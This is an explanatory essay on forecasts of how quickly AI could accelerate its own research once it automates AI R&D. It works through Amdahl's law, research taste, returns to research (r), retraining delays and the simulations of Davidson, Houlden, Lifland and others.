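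Suppose an experiment needs one day of design, four of coding, four of running and one of analysis. Workers who are 30 times faster cut the six days of labour to 0.2, so the whole experiment takes 4.2 days instead of 10, which is 2.4 times faster. Even infinitely fast workers would make it only 2.5 times faster, because the run would still take four days. This is Amdahl's law again, this time applied to work that faster workers can't speed up. The table shows how much more the company would gain if it could also shorten the run.

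| Running time | Cycle time with labour 30 times faster | Speed-up from the original 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 4.2 days | 2.4 times |
| 2 days | 2.2 days | 4.5 times |
| 1 day | 1.2 days | 8.3 times |
| 0.2 days (about 5 hours) | 0.4 days | 25 times |

A superhuman coder speeds up only the coding, so it would make the cycle in this example just 1.7 times faster. The rest of its estimated fivefold speed-up would have to come from shorter or more useful runs, for instance from concentrating chips on the best project.

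When a company concentrates its chips on one experiment at a time, each experiment can build on the result of the last, but the total number of experiments doesn't increase. A company that runs four experiments in sequence, each taking a day, finishes as many in four days as one that splits the same chips among all four at once.

Fast workers could also overlap their experiments. Lifland's model allows each team up to three runs at once. In the example, a human team finishes an experiment every six days, because each one needs six days of labour. A team 30 times faster could keep three runs going and finish one about every 1.4 days. The faster team would complete about four times as many experiments but also need about four times as many chips, which a company with a fixed stock would have to take from other teams.

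### Can better experiments make up for slow ones?

Amdahl's law limits the number of cycles but not the progress made in each, because better researchers can choose more valuable experiments, as Kokotajlo and Lifland reply. But if runs still take four days, a superhuman AI researcher needs about ten times as much progress per cycle to reach the multiplier of 25. In the survey of eight researchers, going from median to top research taste increased progress by a factor of 3.25, which would bring the total multiplier in this example to only about 8.

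In Lifland's model of research taste, a team with taste *T* looks at *T* randomly chosen experiments and runs the one with the largest expected gain per hour of its workers' time. Suppose that every experiment takes the same amount of labour and that each standard deviation doubles an experiment's value. The best of 10 is then typically worth 2.9 times as much as an ordinary experiment, the best of 100 is worth 5.7 times as much and the best of 1,000 is worth 9.5 times as much. If each standard deviation multiplies the value by four, the best of 10 is worth 8 times as much and the best of 1,000 nearly 90 times.

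Good research taste can make up for slow runs if a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest and an AI can recognise them in advance. Even perfect taste isn't enough if most plausible experiments are about equally useful. Nobody has measured how widely their value varies.

### What small, quick experiments can miss

Training a smaller model shortens an experiment, but it can make a major discovery look minor, because some improvements matter much more in large models than in small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls progress scale-invariant if it adds the same capability at every training budget, and scale-dependent if the gain changes with the budget.

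The best evidence on which kind has mattered more comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed modern improvements to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate savings.

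They then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, grew with compute. Extrapolating this trend to the largest compute budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Estimated saving at 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
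| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

At 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving might be only 20-fold. A company that did all its research at that scale would have seen little of the progress of those years. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might make small models worse but large ones better, and that a company testing only small models would discard these ideas.

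Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for a takeoff on fixed chips. Suppose capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If automated researchers then make the algorithms ten times better, capability stays at 10,000 until the company also has more training compute.

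Cunningham and colleagues seem too confident in calling it conclusive that past progress has mostly favoured large scales, because the figure of 352 is extrapolated from tiny models to budgets many thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. But they might have found a smaller difference if they had tuned the LSTMs better at every size. They also didn't test improvements in data, or the later training that gives models many of their most useful skills.

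Their results also partly support using small experiments. Nearly all the post-2017 changes they tested seemed to help by about the same factor at every size, so a quick test would have measured them correctly. The Transformer's advantage grew with size, but they detected this using only small models, by comparing runs of several sizes. A single small run would have missed it.

Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI used this kind of extrapolation to predict some of GPT-4's properties from experiments with less than a thousandth of its training compute. A run with a thousandth of the compute of a 100-day run would take about 2.4 hours on the same chips, if it could use them all efficiently. However, OpenAI was predicting how one design would perform, which is easier than predicting which of many new designs will perform best.

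Extrapolation can also go badly wrong. In 2020, researchers used fairly small runs to estimate how companies should divide extra compute between larger models and more data. They recommended too little data, partly because their models were so small. The mistake barely affected performance at small scales, so researchers had little reason to suspect it from small experiments. The "better balance" in the table is the correction made in 2022.

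Another possible explanation for the pattern is that companies found methods that suit large runs because they had more compute every year and were looking for ways to use it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that get more from small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Eth and Davidson raise the less hopeful possibility that each increase in compute gave researchers a fresh set of easy improvements to find, in which case progress on fixed chips would get harder more quickly than past data suggest. Researchers could test how much scale matters by comparing how much new methods improve models at several fixed training budgets, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves that to future work.

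### Does each generation have to wait for a training run?

Even if researchers find improvements quickly, a company may have to train a new model to benefit from them. If each training run takes three months, the company can train only four generations a year, one after another. Progress could still speed up if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before.

Eth and Davidson think that retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion but probably not prevent one, because better algorithms can also shorten the runs. Suppose training takes two months and becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model better. If the first run takes *t* months and each later run takes *k* times as long as the one before, then even an endless series of runs takes only

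total training time = *t* / (1 − *k*)

If the first run takes two months, an endless series of runs would take 20 months in total with each run 10% shorter than the last, or 8 months with each 25% shorter.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much using efficiency gains to shorten training would slow acceleration. He assumed that software efficiency must double about five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where research would go twice as fast after a single doubling, the whole cycle would need two, so retraining would have a much larger effect on the fastest takeoffs.

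Davidson's numerical model gives longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software efficiency is already doubling every month, about ten times faster than in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model, though in reality progress would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, with a 100-day first run | Retraining, with a 30-day first run |
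|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the numerical model, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the simpler calculation. This is because the simpler calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while the numerical model starts with a long run and very fast research. Some of the delay may also come from having less compute for research rather than from waiting, because the version with retraining uses half its compute for training and the other version uses all of it for research. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than 10 months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or AI can improve a lot without retraining.

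Training runs have been getting longer, but that could change quickly. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI later lowered the limit to about nine months and expected companies to reach it around 2027. By the same reasoning, faster progress makes shorter runs worthwhile. If a company can't change its method partway through a run, and the available methods improve at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for a run that must finish by a given date is 1/*g*. When software doubles every month, *g* is about 0.69 a month, so the best length is about 44 days. During a fast takeoff, companies would probably choose much shorter runs than they do now.

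How easily a company can shorten a run also depends on the kind of improvement it finds. A method that needs half as much data halves the number of steps, but one that needs a model half the size shortens the run only if each step gets faster. That is difficult if the chips already spend much of their time exchanging data. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't divide training among enough chips. This limit could be a serious obstacle, because Davidson's model starts with a run of 10²⁹ operations, five times the size at which Epoch AI expects data movement to become a problem.

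A company could avoid much of the waiting by improving models it has already trained. It could give them better tools and scaffolding, make them cheaper to run, train them further for a short time or replace parts of them. Davidson's calculation without retraining is meant for improvements like these, so a real takeoff might fall between the columns of the table. Eth and Davidson accept that such improvements could run out. They also accept that a company might not be able to keep shortening its training runs, because efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also be used to make the next model better.

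## Does progress speed up or fade once AI does the research?

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if better software adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and much of the disagreement is about how to account for AI becoming smarter as well as needing less compute to run.

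### The law of motion

Most forecasters start from an equation that the economist Chad Jones proposed in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Apart from a constant, this is the earlier equation for technological progress, with *A* standing for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for research labour. The left side is how fast *A* is rising, λ is the parallelisation penalty, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 0, a staff of constant size can keep doubling efficiency at regular intervals. If β and λ are both 1, the staff has to double every time efficiency does to keep the growth rate steady.

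Forecasters combine the two exponents into a single number, the returns to research:

*r* = λ / β

Roughly, *r* is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

When AI does all the research, labour depends on efficiency. Suppose that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate then becomes *A*^(λ−β), which rises along with *A* if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes

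2^(λ(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, that is 0.89 times as long if *r* is 1.2, and 1.35 times as long if *r* is 0.7. The earlier examples, in which each doubling took 1.5 or 3 times as much work as the last, correspond to an *r* of about 1.7 and 0.63.

The table assumes the first doubling takes a month. A λ of 0.3 is closer to what forecasters use once they allow for duplicated work and limited compute.

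| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last, λ = 1 | Time for ten doublings, λ = 1 | Length of each doubling compared with the last, λ = 0.3 | Time for ten doublings, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 54 months | 1.09 | 15 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 0.97 | 8.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 0.87 | 5.8 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If λ is 1, the time they take depends heavily on whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.2. If λ is 0.3, they take less than twice as long at *r* = 0.7 as at *r* = 1.2. In the long run *r* still decides the outcome, because above 1 each doubling is enough shorter than the last that an endless series of them would fit into a finite time (about nine months for *r* = 1.2 and λ = 1), although in reality something else would stop progress first.

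### Measuring r from past research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found their best data in computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each update improves its play, and the researchers converted these gains into savings in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the tipping point, but the true value could easily be above it.

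A simpler way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish, 55% a year divided by 23% gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The shortcut is reliable only when efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for long enough that the pace of progress has settled.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for *r* and updated it on that one data point.

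| Field | Progress | Median estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Computing time saved, 2013 to 2024 | 0.83 |
| Image recognition | Training efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012 to 2022 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data efficiency doubled every 11 months, 2015 to 2019 | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997 to 2018 | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a way of finding the best plan within given limits | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998 to 2018 | 1.1 |
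| The whole US economy | Productivity growth, 1948 to 2014 | 0.25 |

Four of the five software estimates are above 1, though none by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results and puts more weight on chess because the chess data are much better.

All these estimates depend on having the right measure of effort. Using data on the US economy, Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They did find an effect in the chess data, but they call the evidence weaker than they would like.

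Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms of every kind. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so *r* would be 4. They tell readers to take this with "an especially large grain of salt", and that caution is warranted because the estimate uses the same shortcut that went wrong for chess.

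### Cheaper AI or smarter AI?

A company can use a better training method to get the same AI for less compute, or a smarter AI for the same compute. The estimates in the table include only the compute savings. Eth and Davidson argue that smarter AI matters more, because new abilities have added far more to AI's usefulness than cheaper versions of old ones, and developers generally choose the most powerful model they can get.

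To include smarter AI in *r*, forecasters have to decide how many extra copies of the old AI a smarter one would be worth. Davidson and Houlden did this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started with the estimate for image recognition and made five adjustments to it.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
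| Better training also makes AI smarter | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and other improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer develop methods for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Companies will have found many easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The hardware adjustment comes from two estimates of how long training efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI found 9 months, but OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found 16. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to new methods that work only on larger hardware, and multiply *r* by 9/16.

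A guest post by Henry Josephson for Epoch AI supports a reduction of this kind. He reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find.

The reduction from 4 to 3 looks small, given that Davidson and Houlden's model weights labour and compute equally in research. If compute for useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, labour would account for only half of past progress, and this step should have cut *r* to 2. The remaining steps would then bring it to about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that companies can't run many more near-frontier experiments than before. Whether *r* is above or below 1 therefore depends partly on the same issue that separates Whitfill and Wu's two models.

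According to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a larger downward adjustment to the effective *r*. If compute accounts for about two thirds of research input, AI labour can increase only the other third, which cuts the effective *r* to a third of its value and puts it below 1. Forecasters also apply Jones's equation far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it, according to the summary.

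Davidson and Houlden also estimated *r* from efficiency gains alone, without counting any benefit from smarter AI. They got between 1 and 2, so they think *r* could well be above 1 even then. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. By their own reasoning, then, progress probably accelerates only if smarter AI is worth much more than extra copies of the old AI.

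Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast attributes even more progress to smarter AI. They assume that 50% more research makes AI researchers about five times as productive. That is 2.3 doublings of productivity from 0.58 doublings of research, so *r* is about 4 with no growth in hardware. If the extra research took ten human-only years instead of five, *r* would be 2.3. They argue that an old method might never match a new AI, which is a good reason to expect efficiency data to miss some progress, but the size of the correction still depends on their guess of five years.

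### Three years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden used *r* in a simulation with three main inputs. The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times faster.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when this AI arrives. They use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. With equal weights for labour and compute and a λ of 0.6, their equation gives a speed-up of 5.5 times from faster thinking and 2.8 times from extra workers, which multiply to about 15 times. They chose the lower median of 8 to be conservative.

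The second input is *r*, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. This gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which ranges from 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. The model holds compute constant and assumes that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so fitting three years of ordinary AI progress into one year takes six years' worth of software progress.

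| Amount of progress at the recent rate | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year results to 60% and 20%, and warn that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

Those two results depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up. Making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times faster than before, and making ten years of progress requires it to improve 20 times faster. Under Davidson and Houlden's chosen range, the initial speed-up has about a 60% chance of exceeding sixfold and a 17% chance of exceeding 20-fold. They would therefore have got nearly the same answers if progress had stayed at its new speed all year, since the cases where it accelerates roughly cancel out the cases where it fades.

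Acceleration matters more for short bursts of progress. Three years of progress in four months requires an 18-fold speed-up. The initial jump alone would provide this about 21% of the time, compared with 41% in the simulation. Ten years in four months requires a 60-fold speed-up, which is beyond the range of the initial jump, so the simulation's 12% chance of this comes entirely from acceleration.

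The one-year forecast is therefore less sensitive to the dispute over *r* than it first appears, but it depends heavily on the initial speed-up. The evidence for that speed-up is mostly small surveys and guesses about working with far more labour.

Three years of progress is about the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3. To illustrate six years of progress, Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times faster. A company could go from 30,000 AIs at the level of a top expert to 30 million, each better than the top expert by about three times the gap between a top and a median expert. That would exceed AI 2027's threshold for a superintelligent AI researcher.

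A second version of the simulation lets AI speed up research gradually before it takes over completely. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement, because researchers haven't yet found as many of the easy gains. Even so, Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20% chance to a takeoff faster than the median forecast in AI 2027.

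### How limits make an explosion fade

No software could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. Better software can therefore only improve what given hardware can do up to a limit, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away this limit is by comparing AI with the human brain.

They assume the first AI to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations to train. A person's lifetime learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴, so matching human learning would make training 10,000 times more efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that this gap is between 100 and 1,000,000 times.

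They think AI could then learn far more efficiently than humans. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far less for its size than language models receive. If the rules for training language models also applied to brains, a better balance between connections and data would improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. They think an AI could gain another factor of 3 to 10 by training only on relevant material, and a further factor of 3 to 300 from better explanations than any human student gets. It also would not have to follow biological rules, such as each connection learning only from its neighbours.

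Multiplying all the gains they estimate gives 4 to 14 further factors of ten. They cut the upper figure to 10 in case they had counted some twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat each factor of ten as a year of progress.

The comparison at least shows that much more efficient learning is possible, because people already do it. But nobody knows whether the rules for language models apply to brains. The largest measured gain that Davidson and Houlden found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in training a model like GPT-2, and they call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty".

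In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating once *r* drops below 1, which can happen long before the limit. If *r* starts at the median of 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With a limit 11 factors of ten away, software will have improved about 70-fold by then. If *r* starts at 3.6, acceleration continues for almost three quarters of the doublings, or about eight factors of ten with the same limit.

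Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the true decline in returns could look very different. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or they might collapse early, perhaps because further progress needs enormous experiments.

### A fizzle can still be fast

Progress that starts fast can still produce a large total gain as it slows. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in ten months, which they think is roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The example involves no new chips and starts with AI that can already do all the research.

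This example uses a λ of 1, which makes progress fade quickly. With a λ of 0.3 and the same *r*, each doubling takes only 9% longer than the last, so more than eight doublings fit into a year and software improves over 300-fold. A lower λ means a larger parallelisation penalty. Adding researchers then helps less, which makes the initial jump smaller, but progress also depends less on whether the supply of researchers keeps up.

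Someone who is sure that *r* is below 1 can rule out a very fast first year only if they also expect a small initial jump, for example because compute for experiments limits what extra labour can do.

### Is the feedback strong enough already?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could sustain its own acceleration before AI does all the research. Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

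(return to research) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score.

For the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes twice the research effort of the last. For the third elasticity, they use past data on compute and capability, which imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. To reach the threshold, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15%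 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers now produce four times as much with AI, as Anthropic's staff reported in its survey, each point corresponds to a compounding gain in output of about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

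The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be, but Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough and say they have almost no direct evidence for the middle elasticity. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures how much AI helps people with their tasks, which is only part of research effort.

Other plausible numbers could reverse the result. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, rather than threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But the return of 1 comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut that overestimated *r* almost threefold for chess. A similar error here would raise the threshold to more than 40%.

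The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. For example, if researchers' output had doubled over the last five points, each would have added about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle elasticity from company spending. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer suggests that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI workers. The resulting gain in total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running those workers. For total effort to rise 15% per point, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on them. The researchers think the share is still low, which suggests that today's feedback is much weaker than their 9% figure implies.

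By the same figures, doubling training efficiency is equivalent to between one and two doublings in the number of AI workers. Davidson and Houlden used two, the top of this range, as their allowance for smarter AI. An allowance of one would halve their final estimate of *r* to 0.6. The older research can't establish which value is right, because it combined two studies with different tasks and models.

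### Spurts and narrow acceleration

Even if the feedback passes the threshold, progress may speed up only temporarily, because AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

They cite an experiment that looks like a small spurt, in which METR gave agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding more, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents' results came from a single run, so the point at which they stalled is uncertain.

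AI progress could also accelerate in some kinds of work and not others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop can continue if only the narrow abilities improve. AI might keep getting better at optimising code, proving theorems and other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at jobs where good data are scarce. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all kinds of work.

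A narrow acceleration could raise algorithmic efficiency as fast as any of these models predict and still leave AI far short of superintelligence, which has to excel at every cognitive task. But the acceleration might also become broad. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. An AI using that algorithm could quickly pick up other kinds of work.

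### Feedback through money

These calculations mostly hold the number of chips fixed, but better AI also earns money, which companies can spend on more chips and data. When Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the software and economic loops sum to more than 1. If the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, as their rough estimate implies, the economic loops would need to add more than about 0.4. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide most of the money these companies spend.

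Economic loops are slower because they require building chips and data centres. But Epoch AI thinks the conditions for an explosion driven by both software and hardware are much easier to meet than those for one driven by software alone.

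## What do models that combine labour, compute and research taste predict?

The AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. The fastest cases mostly depend on AI getting better at research taste, because a company with limited chips soon has more coders than it can use. METR's simpler model, which leaves out taste, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. Software improves enormously in this model, but its percentage rate of improvement tends to fall.

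The 26% and 43% come from a model with 33 parameters, set to Lifland's preferred values. Some of these values come from data and the rest are guesses. The model uses the same equations for three stages of AI progress. AI first automates coding, then acquires the research taste of the best humans, and then improves itself after human researchers have become obsolete.

### When AI can do all the coding

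The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff. To predict when the AC will arrive, the AI Futures Project has to estimate how much effective compute it needs. The December 2025 version of its model does this by extrapolating AI's time horizon, METR's measure of how long a coding task can take a human before AI becomes unreliable at it. Kokotajlo is unsure whether a time horizon of one month would be enough for an AC or whether it would need 100 years.

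He and Lifland expect each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of any length, which means an infinite time horizon that steady doubling would never reach. METR objects that the model is far too sensitive to this assumption, since changing the one parameter that controls it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

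In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which now gets the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes the company's software engineers. In its simplest form, this method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the doubling takes five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

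All three methods give similar dates. This agreement is mild support at best, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Until the AC arrives, the model also has to combine the work of human and AI coders. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks and does those it can already do more efficiently. The company divides its human coders and AI workers optimally among the tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones AI can't do limit the total coding labour. Suppose AI did 90% of the tasks instantly and the human coders all moved to the remaining 10%. Each of those tasks would get ten times as many people as before, and total coding labour in the model would be about 32 times as high.

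### From coding to experiments

More coding labour is useful only if it leads to more experiments. The model calls the rate of useful experimentation "experiment throughput", and calculates it with the production function that Davidson used for compute bottlenecks:

throughput = [α × (*C*^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (*L*^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*C* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is coding labour, both scaled to equal 1 today. The exponent of 0.5 on labour is the parallelisation penalty, λ, so 100 times as many coders count as 10 times as many. Compute also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much counts as about 4.5 times as much. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which makes labour and compute weak complements, so adding coding labour alone helps only up to a limit.

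To see how this works, take 900 times today's coding labour, the same compute and an illustrative α of 0.5. The parallelisation penalty reduces 900 to 30. Then

throughput = [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30^(−0.155)]^(1/−0.155) ≈ 4.4

So 900 times as much coding makes experimentation only 4.4 times faster, and even this may be too high. Lifland estimates that unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times faster, which implies an α of roughly two thirds. With that α, the same calculation gives a speedup of only 2.7 times. But Lifland's estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200 times.

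The formula also predicts that with a tenth of today's compute and the same coders, throughput would fall to 45% of its present level if α is 0.5, and to 36% if α is two thirds. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% in the AI 2027 forecast. The match doesn't validate the formula, because its parameters come from guesses about this kind of case. No one has measured the parameters at the ratios of labour to compute that a takeoff would involve.

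### Why taste matters more than coding

Throughput measures how much experimenting a company does. To get from there to progress, the model multiplies by the value of the experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7 and gets 3.7 times as much out of the same experiments. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, and the model continues this pattern beyond the human range until taste approaches an upper limit. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is 9.3 standard deviations above the median. Without the limit, its taste would be 3.7³, or about 51.

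The table uses the same illustrative α of 0.5 and leaves compute for experiments unchanged.

| Coding labour | Research taste | Throughput | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times today's | 1 (median human) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 times today's | 1 (median human) | 13 | 13 |
| 900 times today's | 3.7 (best human) | 4.4 | 16 |
| 900 times today's | 51 (SIAR) | 4.4 | about 220 |

Going from 900 to a million times the coding labour helps less than replacing median taste with the best human taste. Further improvements in coding soon add little, but the production function sets no limit on the gains from better taste, because taste multiplies the whole result. In effect, the model assumes that an AI with better taste needs fewer chips for each discovery. If noisy results or a shortage of good ideas limit how much anyone can learn from an experiment, the estimate in the last row is far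 too high.

In the second stage, AI's taste rises from the AC's level to the best human researcher's, at which point it becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The company's taste is the average of its remaining researchers, and AI replaces anyone whose taste is worse than its own. At first it replaces only the weakest, so the average barely changes. Once AI passes most of the staff, the average rises with each new AI system. A simple average probably undervalues the best human researchers, who can set the direction for hundreds of colleagues. If so, the company already benefits from much of their taste, and a SAR would add less than the model predicts.

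How long this stage takes depends on how much AI coding has already sped up research, how good the AC's taste is when it arrives, and how quickly taste improves after that. An AC that already has the taste of a top researcher would skip the stage.

### The taste-only singularity

After the SAR, AI does all the research. If its taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress would keep accelerating through better taste alone, without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

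The condition follows from two relationships. Software efficiency, *S*, improves according to Jones's equation, d*S*/d*t* = research effort × *S*^(1−β), where a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With compute and coding fixed, research effort rises in proportion to *S*^*m*, so the growth rate of software is proportional to *S*^(*m*−β). It increases only if *m* is greater than β. Each doubling of research speed then takes

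2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity. Taste has to double for research to go twice as fast, which takes about four doublings of software efficiency, or a 16-fold improvement. Ideas get harder to find slightly faster than better taste can make up for.

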